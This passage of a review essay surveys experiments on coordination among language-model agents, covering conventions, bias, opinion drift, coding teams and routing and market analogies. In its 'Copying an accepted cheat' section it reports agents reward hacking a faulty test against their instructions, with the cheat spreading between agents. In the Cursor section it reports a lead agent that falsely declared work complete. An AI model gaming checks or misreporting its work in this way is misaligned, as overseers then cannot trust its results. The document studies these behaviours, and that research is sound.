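People also supplied much of the organisation. Before the main training, Jha and colleagues had the agents imitate scripted explorers that claimed branches and reported dead ends in fixed phrases. After this stage, teams succeeded 84.9% of the time, and they kept using the same two kinds of message after the main training. Without these demonstrations, trained teams reached 13.5%, slightly less than independent agents at 15.1%. The maze results therefore show that agents can improve a procedure that people wrote for them, but the number task is better evidence that they can develop one themselves.

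Communication also spread mistakes between agents, which can't happen when they search independently. In about a third of the teams that failed, an agent had read a false report that the branch with the exit was empty. Teams that received such a report succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 89% for the others.

Jha and colleagues used models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards, and trained each version only once. They did not include a team with an orchestrator. But they showed that a shared reward can teach agents to cooperate where individual rewards fail, and they compared the result with a fair version of best-of-N, which few other studies do.

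### Agents that build on one another's work

In SwarmWorld, which Subhadeep Pal, Fiona Wang and Markus Buehler published in August 2026, agents can share discoveries through the things they make as well as through messages. According to Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026), hundreds of language-model agents start out identical and build lasting objects in a shared simulated space. Responding to objects that others have made is a form of stigmergy, but these agents can also work out what an object is for.

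Pal, Wang and Buehler compared connected societies of agents with agents that worked separately. They concluded that there is a "bounded form of swarm advantage" (quoted in *SwarmWorld*, Downes's 2026 commentary on their paper). Interaction helped most when the aim was to build and maintain a whole body of technology, and less when it was to find a single record-setting object.

The maze formula suggests a reason. Setting a record takes only one lucky agent, so many separate attempts are already a good strategy, and agents that copy one another may all search in the same place. A body of technology needs many parts that work together and agents that keep them in order, so no single attempt can replace exchange between agents.

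Some agents in SwarmWorld came to specialise in exploring, building, maintaining things or passing on ideas, although nobody had assigned these roles. They formed lasting clusters, with a few agents connecting the clusters. This is closer to emergent coordination than anything in Kim and colleagues' experiments. But specialisation is not necessarily useful. To show that it is, researchers would need to compare this society with one whose agents cannot specialise or one whose roles somebody has assigned.

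In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) gave three agents hardly any instructions. The agents had no memory between turns, but they could send messages and write to a shared store of text that gradually decayed, like a scent trail. To preserve anything, they had to keep reading and rewriting it. Across many runs with different models, the agents divided up roles, set rules for managing the store and wrote increasingly elaborate stories about an invented world.

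These agents had no system-level task, so they meet the strict definition of emergent coordination. Without a task to measure performance against, the experiment can't show that such groups perform well. The models had also learned from a vast amount of human writing about teams, rules and myths, so some of their organisation may come from what each agent already knew. An ant's trail-following, by contrast, comes from its local rule.

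*Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (2025) tested language models under the restrictions of a simple robot. Its benchmark, SwarmBench, is unrelated to the later orchestrator benchmark of the same name. The agents move on a grid, see only the cells around them and can exchange messages only with others nearby. Their tasks include surrounding a target, foraging and moving in a flock. The models managed some basic coordination but struggled to plan far ahead when they could see so little. Because all the models face the same restrictions, the results show which ones cope best with a local view. Measuring how much the local view reduces their performance would require a comparison with a planner that sees the whole grid.

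Rahman and colleagues' Boids experiment did have a suitable comparison, and there the language model took about 300 times as long as ordinary code.

Developers can also train a model to follow a local rule. *Waggle* (2026) describes a single local rule for a swarm of anonymous language-model agents. The web-research group described earlier, whose three members bid for the next turn, learned when each member should act. The right comparison for a learned rule is a simple handwritten one, such as taking turns in a fixed order, with the same model and budget. Otherwise, an improvement may come from the extra training rather than from the way the agents organise themselves.

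### Do the tasks explain the differences?

Teams generally did well when they could work on separate parts of a task at the same time, as in financial research, or when each member had information that the others needed, as in the number task. They did badly when each step depended on the one before, as in Minecraft. Customer service is similar because there is only one conversation and each reply depends on the last, so it is not surprising that Yang and Shi's team lost.

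Independent attempts helped mainly when there was a way to recognise a success. In the maze, the search ended as soon as any agent reached the exit, and best-of-N was hard to beat. Kim and colleagues' independent agents had no way to pick out the right answer, and they came last on most benchmarks. Programmers can often run tests to see which of several attempts works, but a company that wants a market analysis has no such test, so it may gain more from agents that check one another.

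Training and instructions explain much of the remaining difference in results. On the same number task with the same model, the success rate rose from under 2% to 93% once the agents had learned to cooperate. Most of the negative results come from models without this training. In *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), models that solved mazes well alone often did worse with a partner, and Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two coding models together did worse than one. These results show that a model can do a task well alone without being able to do it well with others, but they don't show that teams of agents must fail.

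None of these experiments compares a trained team of peers with a trained orchestrator on the same task and budget. The number task would be a good first test. An orchestrator could collect the numbers from its three teammates with three messages, while the s3 teams' procedure delivers twelve, one from each agent to each of the others. With sixteen agents, the orchestrator could use 15 messages, while the s3 procedure would deliver 240.

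But the extra messages also protect against failed transfers. If each transfer succeeds 90% of the time, a single collector in a team of four gets the full list 73% of the time. If all four agents collect the numbers and their failures are independent, at least one gets the full list more than 99% of the time. With sixteen agents, the figures are 21% for the single collector and about 97% for the peers. The orchestrator could improve its chances by asking again for any number that had not arrived, and so could the peers. Neither arrangement protects against an agent that sends the wrong number.

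## Experiments on agreement and bias in groups of language-model agents

Developers usually test a language model alone before running many copies of it together. Several researchers have used small games to find out how well such tests predict the group's behavior. The games are much simpler than the team tasks in the previous section, so it is easier to trace how one agent's choice affects the next.

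### Voting and averaging

Two older theories predict a group's behaviour from facts about its members. The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet analysed majority voting in 1785. If eleven judges answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 92% of the time. This figure approaches 100% as the number of judges grows.

Shared errors make a majority vote less accurate. Suppose one question in five is misleading, and each judge is right 10% of the time on those questions and 85% of the time on the others. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority is now right only 80% of the time, and adding judges doesn't help. On a misleading question, about ten of the eleven judges agree on the wrong answer, so near-unanimous agreement doesn't prove that they are right. Copies of the same language model learned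 from the same text, so they probably share many errors.

In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot described a group of judges who each repeatedly move to a weighted average of their own opinion and their neighbours'. Suppose judge A gives a claim a probability of 0.9, while B and C give it 0.3. If A and B meet halfway, both move to 0.6. If B and C then do the same, both move to 0.45. The average of all three stays at 0.5, and after enough conversations they all end up close to it. In this model, no opinion ever falls outside the range of the starting opinions. If the two judges in each conversation always move equally, the starting opinions determine where the group ends up, and the network of who talks to whom affects only how long it takes.

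### Agreeing on a meaningless choice

*AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2025) tests whether agents can agree on one of two options when neither is better. Half the agents start with the label "k" and half with "z". At each step, a program picks one agent at random, shows it the labels of all the others and asks it to choose which label to support. The agents have no memory, and the prompt doesn't ask them to agree. The outcome is unplanned, but the rule isn't local, because every agent sees the whole group's labels.

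For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent picks k roughly followed the formula

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m is the number of agents with k minus the number with z, divided by the size of the group. Tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The constant β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, sets how strongly agents follow the majority.

Suppose 30 of 50 agents have k, so that m is 0.2. If β is 0.5, the next agent picks k with probability 0.55, which is less than k's current share of 0.6, so the majority tends to shrink. If β is 1, the probability is almost exactly 0.6. If β is 2, it is 0.69, and the majority grows. A majority therefore lasts only if β is above 1, much as the ants settled on one branch only if the exponent was above 1.

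Complete agreement needs a stronger majority force. When everyone else has k, an agent picks z with probability of about e<sup>−2β</sup>. A group of N agents therefore has about Ne<sup>−2β</sup> dissenters per round, which is less than one only if β is above (ln N)/2. For 50 agents, the threshold is about 1.96. With β at 1.5, the group would usually have around 46 or 47 agents on one side and would rarely be unanimous.

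For most of the models, β falls as the group grows, while the threshold rises. They cross at the critical group size, which was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group in the experiment. Above the critical size, the time needed to agree grows exponentially.

De Marzo and colleagues compare these sizes with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 200 relationships. The comparison is loose, because maintaining relationships is a different task from picking a label after seeing a complete list of everyone's choices. Many groups also don't need unanimity, as the bees' quorum shows. The formula applies only when agents have almost no preference between the labels. It no longer fitted when the labels were "yes" and "no", because the models strongly preferred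 "yes".

Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, repeated the measurement with six models to find out why β falls. Agents followed a strong majority, such as 75 to 25, in groups of every size, but some models responded worse to a weak majority as the list of opinions grew longer. When Itkin added the totals for each label to GPT-4o's prompt, its majority force stopped falling. Itkin concludes that the critical size reflects how well a model reads a long list.

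Itkin also found that GPT-4o's answers did not get worse with longer lists when it was asked only which label was more common, which complicates this explanation. De Marzo and colleagues also found that length had little effect on simple counting. The model can apparently find a weak majority in a long list, but doesn't always do so when asked to choose a label to support. Whatever the explanation, a developer could probably remove the limit by adding one line to the prompt.

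The two analyses also define the limit differently. Itkin requires only that β stay above 1, so DeepSeek's model, whose β stays at about 1.9, has no critical size. Under the stricter condition for unanimity, its limit would be about 45 agents, although about 97% of agents in larger groups would still share a label.

### Bias that appears only in a group

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) gave agents much less information. A program repeatedly paired two agents at random from a group of 24, and each of the two named one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see the results of its own last five games, but its prompt did not mention a larger group. With three of the four models, the groups agreed on a letter by about round 15, and groups of 200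 also reached agreement. This is emergent coordination in the strict sense, because each agent tried only to match its current partner.

The groups did not choose all letters equally often. In a version with only the letters Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 70B began without a detectable preference, choosing M 50.8% of the time. They chose it 48.7% of the time in their second game and 56.3% in their third.

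The cause was a difference in how the model responded to failure, which a test of its first choice could not have revealed. An agent that played Q against M, then switched to M and met Q, played M next 55% of the time. If the model had treated the letters alike, an agent with the same history but the letters swapped would have played Q next 55% of the time, but it did so only 15% of the time. This small advantage gave M more matches, and agents nearly always repeated a letter that had just matched, so positive feedback moved the group towards M.

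*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) measured how likely a model was to choose each of two words after each of the 1,365 possible histories of up to five games. Groups of simulated agents that chose words with these probabilities behaved much like groups of real language-model agents, so testing individual agents more thoroughly did make it possible to predict the group's behaviour.

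The outcome of the simulations also depended on group size. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups of three settled on "African" 60% of the time. That share rose to 72% for groups of ten, 98% for groups of 100, and 100% for groups of 1,000. Testing only groups of three would have missed most of this bias. Larger groups were more predictable because a few chance matches at the start had less effect.

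Interaction could reverse a preference. Single Llama agents favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Flint and colleagues also found that four models had nearly identical preferences between "her" and "his" when tested alone, but groups of agents from two of the models settled on one word and groups from the other two settled on the other.

Once a group has a convention, a committed minority can sometimes overturn it. Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the letter the group had not adopted. The share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% with Llama 3 70B to 67% with Llama 2 70B, compared with about 25% in an earlier experiment with people. Overturning the letter that groups naturally favoured took a larger minority than overturning the less favoured one. With Llama 3.1 70B, groups that started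 on the less favoured letter switched without any committed agents.

The 2% figure corresponds to a single agent in the Llama 3 groups, which had 48 members. Those agents also remembered only three games instead of five, which probably made them easier to sway. The range from 2% to 67% therefore reflects differences in the set-up as well as between models.

Critics have objected that such results may come from the models' training data, which could include descriptions of this well-known game. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that the interesting results are the collective bias and the tipping points, not agents' repetition of a successful word. This defence is reasonable, because familiarity with the game might explain why agents reach agreement, but it is hard to see how it would make them favour M over Q only after two failures.

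### Groups that come to accept false claims

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, tested the averaging theory with factual claims, which, unlike letters, can be true or false. The tests used eight small models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each test began with an invented chat history in which the model had already given a claim some probability. A message then reported another agent's estimate, and the model gave a new estimate of its own. The tests used 45 claims, seven starting estimates, seven estimates from the other agent and four ways of wording the message. Dhayalkar read each new estimate from the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible digits, which avoids random variation between answers.

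The weight that an agent gives to another's opinion is

λ = (x′ − x) / (y − x)

where x is its old estimate, x′ its new one and y the other agent's. An agent that starts at 0.5, hears 0.8 and moves to 0.65 has a λ of 0.5, meaning it has moved halfway. Averaging requires λ to lie between 0 and 1. If the agent moves to 0.45 instead, λ is about −0.17, and no average of 0.5 and 0.8 can produce that.

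Depending on the model, between 5% and 24% of updates moved away from the other agent's opinion, and between 22% and 68% ended outside the range between the two opinions. However, the models also changed their estimates when they received no message. Counting only updates against this drift, between 4% and 38% ended outside the range. Much of what looks like a reaction to another agent is therefore the model's own drift, but the averaging theory fails by either count.

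Small drifts can add up to certainty, whether or not the claim is true. If each round raises the average probability a group assigns to a claim by 0.02, a group that starts at 0.4 will be certain after 30 rounds. Dhayalkar turned the measurements into update rules and ran simulations with 10,000 agents. For four of the eight models, the simulated groups usually came to accept false claims. Groups of twelve actual language-model agents gave similar results. On two false claims, Qwen2.5 7B groups ended at an average probability of 0.73 and Gemma 3 4B groups at 0.79, while Llama 3.1 8B groups ended at 0.14.

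A model's average drift did not always predict which way its group moved. Across all the tests with false claims, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B lowered their estimates slightly, but their groups moved up. The result depends on how a model responds to the particular opinions in its group, so the full table of responses is again a better guide than a single score. Wording also affected the result. In simulations with one model, the final average was 0.30 when agents wrote assertively and 0.61 when they hedged.

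Dhayalkar also found that the network's connectivity explained almost none of the variation in where the simulated groups ended up. In the real groups, changing the network moved the final probability of false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82.

Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, found that the network connecting agents can affect how their opinions change. They had 100 agents debate in pairs whether a ship remains the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. Most Llama 3.2 3B agents moved towards "agree" when they often met others who disagreed with them, but opinions stayed divided when agents met only like-minded ones. Gemma 3 4B agents barely changed their opinions on any network until the researchers told them what their neighbours thought.

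These results are compatible because the two experiments varied different things. Dhayalkar mainly varied the shape and density of the network, while Cau and colleagues varied whether agents with the same opinion were linked. Network structure probably matters most when it separates agents with opposing opinions.

### A test for structure in the group

Some coordination tasks require agents to behave differently from one another instead of agreeing. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), ten agents each name a number, and the sum has to match a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate and don't know the group's size. After each round they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low.

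If the target is 50 and all ten agents name 7, the sum is 70, which is too high. If they all then drop to 3, the sum is 30, which is too low, and they may keep overshooting. They do better if some hold steady while others adjust. A central planner that chose all ten numbers would avoid this problem, and could find any target from 1 to 500 in at most nine rounds by halving the range of possible targets each time.

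Riedl tested whether such a group is more than a collection of ten separate guessers by looking for information that exists only in a combination of agents. For example, if two people each toss a coin to choose a red or a blue hat, and a bell rings when the hats match, one hat alone reveals nothing about the bell, but the two together predict it perfectly. In the game, Riedl measured whether the group's present error predicted its next error better than the agents' separate guesses did, and whether pairs of agents carried information that neither had alone. For comparison, Riedl shuffled the guesses between agents or shifted them in time, which breaks up any coordination.

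The experiment tested 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received plain instructions. In the second, each agent also had a persona with a name, an occupation and personality traits. The third kept the personas and added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Personas made agents differ from one another more consistently. The current guesses of three agents, taken together, reliably helped to predict the group's next error only in the third condition.

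However, the success rate did not differ significantly between the conditions. The structure that the prompts produced may have helped a little, but the evidence for this indirect effect was borderline (p = 0.053). The test also can't identify which groups are coordinating, because only about 3.5% of single groups passed at the 5% level on the group-error measure, no more than chance would produce. The strong evidence comes from pooling all 600 groups. Thinking about others also caused problems for agents running on Qwen3, a reasoning model, which sometimes got stuck in endless reasoning when they tried to reconcile their own strategy with the group's feedback.

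### Copying an accepted cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied influence in a more practical task. Reward hacking means passing a check by exploiting a flaw in it. Agents had to solve programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified.

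Agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' code that showed whether a program had accepted or rejected it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The jump from 7% to 94% has more than one cause. The team instructions included a sentence explaining that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Among single agents that received this sentence but saw no one else's code, 44% cheated, compared with about 6% of team agents with an empty record and no such sentence. In an experiment where every agent received the sentence, adding one accepted cheat to the record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. The cheat also gave agents a working method for a problem that had no honest solution, so they may have been copying a technique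 as much as following a norm.

Vaid partly separated these explanations by changing only the label. Agents copied the same cheat 96% of the time when the record marked it as accepted, and 68% of the time when an added line said that an audit had reversed the decision. Approval therefore increased copying, but agents often copied the cheat even without it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated anyway.

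The shared record works by stigmergy, like a scent trail, and each accepted cheat makes the next one more likely. Rejected cheats also stay in the record, and Vaid proposes testing whether deleting them would stop the spread. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. In teams with one cheater whose code had no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In a separate experiment, 82% still cheated after a warning if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted.

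Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends on the task.

How agents respond to cheating also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. About 80% of the agents in Vaid's experiments ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Most of the first cheats were planted, so the results don't show how often an outbreak would start by itself. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) tested fourteen models with teammates that the researchers had trained to cheat. Most of the open-weight models hardly ever copied the cheating, perhaps because copying takes skill as well as willingness. According to Vaid,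 an earlier Claude model copied it far more often than GPT-5.5 in that study, so a model's good record on one task may not carry over to another.

### From games to working systems

The exact figures from these games are unlikely to apply to working systems. Many of the models are old or small, and most groups were copies of a single model. In the letter game, agents received no outside information that could have corrected them. A working team gets such information from customers, test results and managers, although Vaid's experiments show that a faulty test can itself start the problem.

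The methods are more useful than the figures. A developer can test an agent with the kinds of messages, lists and records that other agents would produce, as well as with an empty history, and measure how its choices change. This takes little effort and would have revealed the bias towards M, the drift towards false claims and the copying of cheats, but it is much easier for simple games than for real work. With two words and five remembered games there are 1,365 histories to test, but with ten words there are about ten billion. An agent that reads emails or computer code can encounter far more situations than anyone could list, so developers have to test a sample and then run whole groups, preferably of several sizes, to look for effects that the sample missed.

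## Evidence from networks, warehouses, markets and software projects

Working systems often face years of faults, rivals and customers that a benchmark leaves out. But engineers choose central planning only where they expect it to work and use local rules elsewhere, so two systems that do similar jobs usually differ in other ways besides how they coordinate.

### Routes across the internet and inside Google

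The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately owned networks, and nobody computes the best routes for it as a whole. Through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), each network announces to its neighbours which destinations it can reach and which networks lie on the way. Each network's operator sets a policy for choosing among the routes it receives, which often depends on who pays whom, and decides which routes to pass on.

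Routing policies can conflict even when each is reasonable on its own. Suppose networks A, B and C all have direct links to the same destination. A prefers to route through B, B through C, and C through A, but only while that neighbour uses its own direct link. All three start on their direct links, and A switches first, to the route through B. When B switches to the route through C, A's route gets longer, so A returns to its direct link. C can now go through A, which lengthens B's route, so B returns to its direct link and A switches again. No combination of routes satisfies all three policies, so the cycle can repeat forever. Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong (2002) proved in *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing* that deciding whether routes can settle is NP-hard, even when every policy is known.

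In practice, commercial incentives prevent most such loops. Gao and Rexford (2001) proved in *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination* that routes always settle if every network prefers routes through its paying customers, passes on routes learned from non-customers only to its customers, and is never indirectly its own customer. If A, B and C each preferred their neighbour because that neighbour paid them, they would form a ring of customers and break the last condition. Networks mostly follow these rules because doing so is profitable, and no one checks the system as a whole.

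Routers can still take tens of minutes to settle on consistent routes after a fault, as Labovitz, Ahuja and colleagues found in *Delayed Internet Routing Convergence* (2000) after two years of creating and recording routing faults. When a destination goes offline, a network tries the next route it has on record, which may use the same dead link, and it can't detect this until its neighbours do. Labovitz and colleagues traced much of the delay to router manufacturers' choices, so local decisions alone don't account for it.

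Google's B4, a private network that links the company's data centres, has a central planner. *B4* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2013) describes this planner as a program with a map of the links and a list of what each application has to send. It divides the capacity by priority and splits traffic over several paths. Some links ran nearly full, and average use was about 70% over long periods. Operators of such networks typically plan for 30–40% to leave room for failures.

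Part of this gain comes from the kind of traffic B4 carried. Much of it was bulk copying between data centres, which can wait when a link fails, and Google could slow down the applications that sent it. An internet provider has no such control over a rival's customers. Providers also keep their contracts secret, so Hayek's objection that no planner can collect the relevant facts applies to the internet but hardly to B4.

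Both designs have had failures that spread far beyond their cause. In February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a route that led nowhere for 256 of YouTube's addresses. A provider in Hong Kong passed the announcement on. Routers prefer a route to a small block of addresses over one to a larger block, so much of the world's YouTube traffic went to Pakistan for about two hours. In June 2019, maintenance software at Google shut down programs that controlled the company's network in several places at once. The routers kept using their last instructions for a few minutes. Capacity then fell, and some customers had trouble for more than four hours. The congestion also slowed the tools that Google's engineers needed to find the fault.

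The owners of centrally planned networks have since divided up the planning. Hong, Mandal and colleagues (2018) report in *B4 and After* that B4's traffic grew a hundredfold in five years, and that Google added layers of hierarchy to handle the growth and partitions to limit the damage from faults. Microsoft split its network into slices with separate controllers. Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2022) report in *Decentralized Cloud Wide-Area Network Traffic Engineering with BlastShield* that the sliced network carried about as much traffic as it had under the earlier central controller, and that losses from controller failures fell by 60%. The Microsoft result is better evidence than a comparison of B4 with the internet because it compares two designs of the same network, but it comes from the engineers who built the new system.

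*A Decentralized SDN Architecture for the WAN* (Krentsel, Saran and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which every router has a map of the whole network and computes its own routes from it. The coordination is still planned, but there is no central planner to fail. In the paper's tests, this network recovered from faults faster than a centrally controlled one.

### Robots on a warehouse floor

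The Kiva robots described earlier receive their jobs from a central program but find their own paths. Amazon bought Kiva in 2012 and announced its millionth warehouse robot in July 2025. Ocado, a British online grocer, centralises more. Its robots drive on top of a grid of stacked crates, and a central program communicates with them about ten times a second. This lets them pass very close to one another at speed, though three collided in a London warehouse in 2021 and started a fire.

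Comparing the output of the two fleets does not show which method of control is better, because their layouts differ. Amazon's robots carry shelves across a floor to human pickers, while Ocado's robots lift crates from a dense grid that people stay off. Keeping people off the grid makes movements easier to predict, which favours a detailed central plan.

Amazon's announcement also introduced DeepFleet, a set of AI models that the company expected to cut the fleet's travel time by 10%. The announcement did not describe a controlled comparison behind this figure. Agaskar, Siva and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFleet*, do compare four models, which they trained on the recorded movements of hundreds of thousands of robots:

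- The robot-centric model predicts what one robot will do from its immediate neighbourhood.
- The robot-floor model relates each robot to the whole floor.
- The image-floor model treats the floor and fleet as a picture with many layers.
- The graph-floor model treats the floor as a network of connected places, and information passes along the connections.

The robot-centric and graph-floor models showed the most promise. Both build in the assumption that robots mostly affect others nearby, and both update each robot whenever something happens to it instead of updating the whole fleet at fixed intervals. A detailed view of the neighbourhood may help more than an undifferentiated view of the whole floor, but the comparison can't separate its effect from that of the update method. The graph-floor model also covers the entire floor, so its success doesn't show that distant robots can be ignored.

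The models had to predict movements, which is a different task from choosing them. A robot's movement over the next few seconds may depend almost entirely on the robots around it, while the best way to prevent a jam may be to send fewer robots into that area ten minutes earlier. The recorded robots were also following instructions from Amazon's planning software, so a model that predicts their movements from local information may be reproducing the results of central decisions, much as MAPF-GPT learned to imitate a central route planner.

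### The market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indexes fell about 5% within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. Staff of the US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

At 2:32 p.m., an investment company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against falling prices. Its program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell within seconds, bought many of the contracts and then began selling them to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about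 200.

This trading made the market look busier than it was. Suppose the volume is 10,000 contracts a minute and the program sells 900. If fast traders pass contracts around until the volume reaches 30,000, the program sells 2,700 in the next minute, although no new buyer has arrived. The extra sales give the fast traders more contracts to pass around, so two rules that different firms wrote for different purposes form a positive feedback loop. The company finished selling in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of that size had taken it more than five hours.

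At 2:45:28, an automatic rule at the futures exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. The price steadied and then rose. Individual shares had no comparable pause. Many firms had programmed their systems to stop trading after sudden price moves, so buyers disappeared. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices more than 60% away from those a few minutes earlier, some at a cent a share and others at $100,000. The contrast suggests that a short pause can help, but the futures contract traded on one exchange, while shares traded on many with different rules.

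The regulators found no participant who had aimed for a crash. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year. Such orders can move a price slightly, letting the trader make a quick profit. He was not trying to crash the market, and how much his orders contributed to the crash is disputed.

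From June 2010, exchanges paused trading for five minutes in any large company's shares that moved by 10% within five minutes. In 2013 they began to replace this rule with price bands. If a share has averaged $40 over the past five minutes and its band is 5%, nobody can trade it below $38 or above $42, and trading pauses if the price stays stuck at a limit for 15 seconds. A separate rule stops the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. It halted trading four times in March 2020.

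A market-wide circuit breaker uses global information but doesn't decide who should buy or sell, so it adds a central control to an otherwise decentralised system. Pauses in individual shares can interfere with one another. On 24 August 2015, trading paused 1,278 times across 471 shares and funds, and traders found it hard to price a fund while some of the shares it held weren't trading.

### Cursor's browser and Anthropic's compiler

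In early 2026, two companies described groups of coding agents that worked for a week or more with little human help. Each company was describing its own product, and neither reports trying the other's design on the same task.

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, began with agents of equal status. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, explains that each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. Agents had to lock the file before claiming a task so that no two would claim the same one. But they kept the lock too long or forgot to release it, and twenty agents got about as much done as two or three.

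A single lock can easily have this effect. Suppose each task takes 20 minutes of coding plus 10 minutes in which the agent holds the lock on the file. The agents can then complete at most six tasks an hour. Three agents can complete that many without waiting, so the other seventeen add nothing.

Lin then let agents read the file freely and rejected an update only if the file had changed since the agent read it. This removed much of the waiting, but the agents now chose small, safe changes and avoided hard problems. In the follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes three more designs. The first had a planner that laid out the work in advance, a lead agent that handed it to workers, and a judge that decided whether to continue. It could go no faster than its slowest worker, and it adjusted badly to new problems. In the next design, the lead agent also did the planning. With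 so many duties, it sometimes stopped work at random, did the workers' jobs itself, or declared the project complete when it wasn't.

The final design has a root planner that writes no code and can hand parts of the project to sub-planners, which can divide them again. Workers take one task each, don't communicate with each other, and send back a report that includes any concerns. Hundreds of agents ran at a time, and over a week their work on a web browser of more than a million lines peaked at about 1,000 changes an hour.

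These figures measure activity better than quality. Lin acknowledges that the agents relied on some outside components they should have written themselves, and critics accused the project of leaving the hard parts to existing open-source software. Cursor also switched from Anthropic's Opus 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 5.2 along the way and rewrote its prompts, which Lin considers more important than the models or the surrounding software. The improvement therefore can't all be due to the planners.

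Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how sixteen agents at Anthropic worked without an orchestrator to write a compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions. Each agent chose its next task, often the most obvious remaining problem, and claimed it by adding a small file named after the task to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the slower one choose again. Coordinating through these shared files is stigmergy. It avoided Cursor's bottleneck because each agent locked only its own task rather than the whole list.

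For most of the project, the agents had hundreds of separate tests, so each could work on a different failing test. Then they tried to compile Linux, the core of an operating system. This was one huge test that failed at the same point for everyone, so all sixteen agents found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler. A new test compiled a random majority of the Linux files with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the result worked, the fault was not in the files the agents' compiler had handled. If it failed, the agent could narrow the search by compiling more of those files with GCC. Suppose the agents' compiler mishandles 20 files and each agent tests a random twentieth of the total. Each agent then has one bad file on average, usually a different one from the other agents', so they can work in parallel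 again. Some files failed only in pairs, and finding those required another technique.

The result was a compiler of 100,000 lines that could build Linux for three kinds of processor and passed 99% of most test suites. It took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. On one kind of processor, it still needs GCC to compile the code for an early stage of booting Linux. The programs it compiles also run more slowly than those GCC produces with all of GCC's optimisations switched off.

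None of the agents was a planner, but Carlini did much of the planning by choosing the tests, splitting the Linux task and giving a few agents special jobs, such as removing duplicated code. A compiler suits this approach unusually well because its correct behaviour is already known in detail and an older program can supply the right answers. A browser requires far more decisions about which features matter, and these depend on a view of the whole product that an agent doesn't need to fix a failing test. Lin found that agents told to implement the official specifications went deep into features that hardly anyone uses. The groups also differed in size, and a method that works for sixteen agents might not work for hundreds.

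The projects also treated errors differently. When Cursor required every change to be free of errors, a single typo could stop the whole system while many agents rushed to fix it. Lin therefore accepted a small, steady number of errors and suggested a final clean-up before release. Carlini's agents began to break old features whenever they added new ones, and stricter automatic tests helped. The right amount of checking probably depends on whether errors stay few or build on one another.

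### Teams that write and check proofs

In Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, a computer checks every step, so agents can't persuade one another that a faulty argument is correct. Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, used about 30,000 agents to translate a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages into Lean. The work took a week and cost about $100,000.

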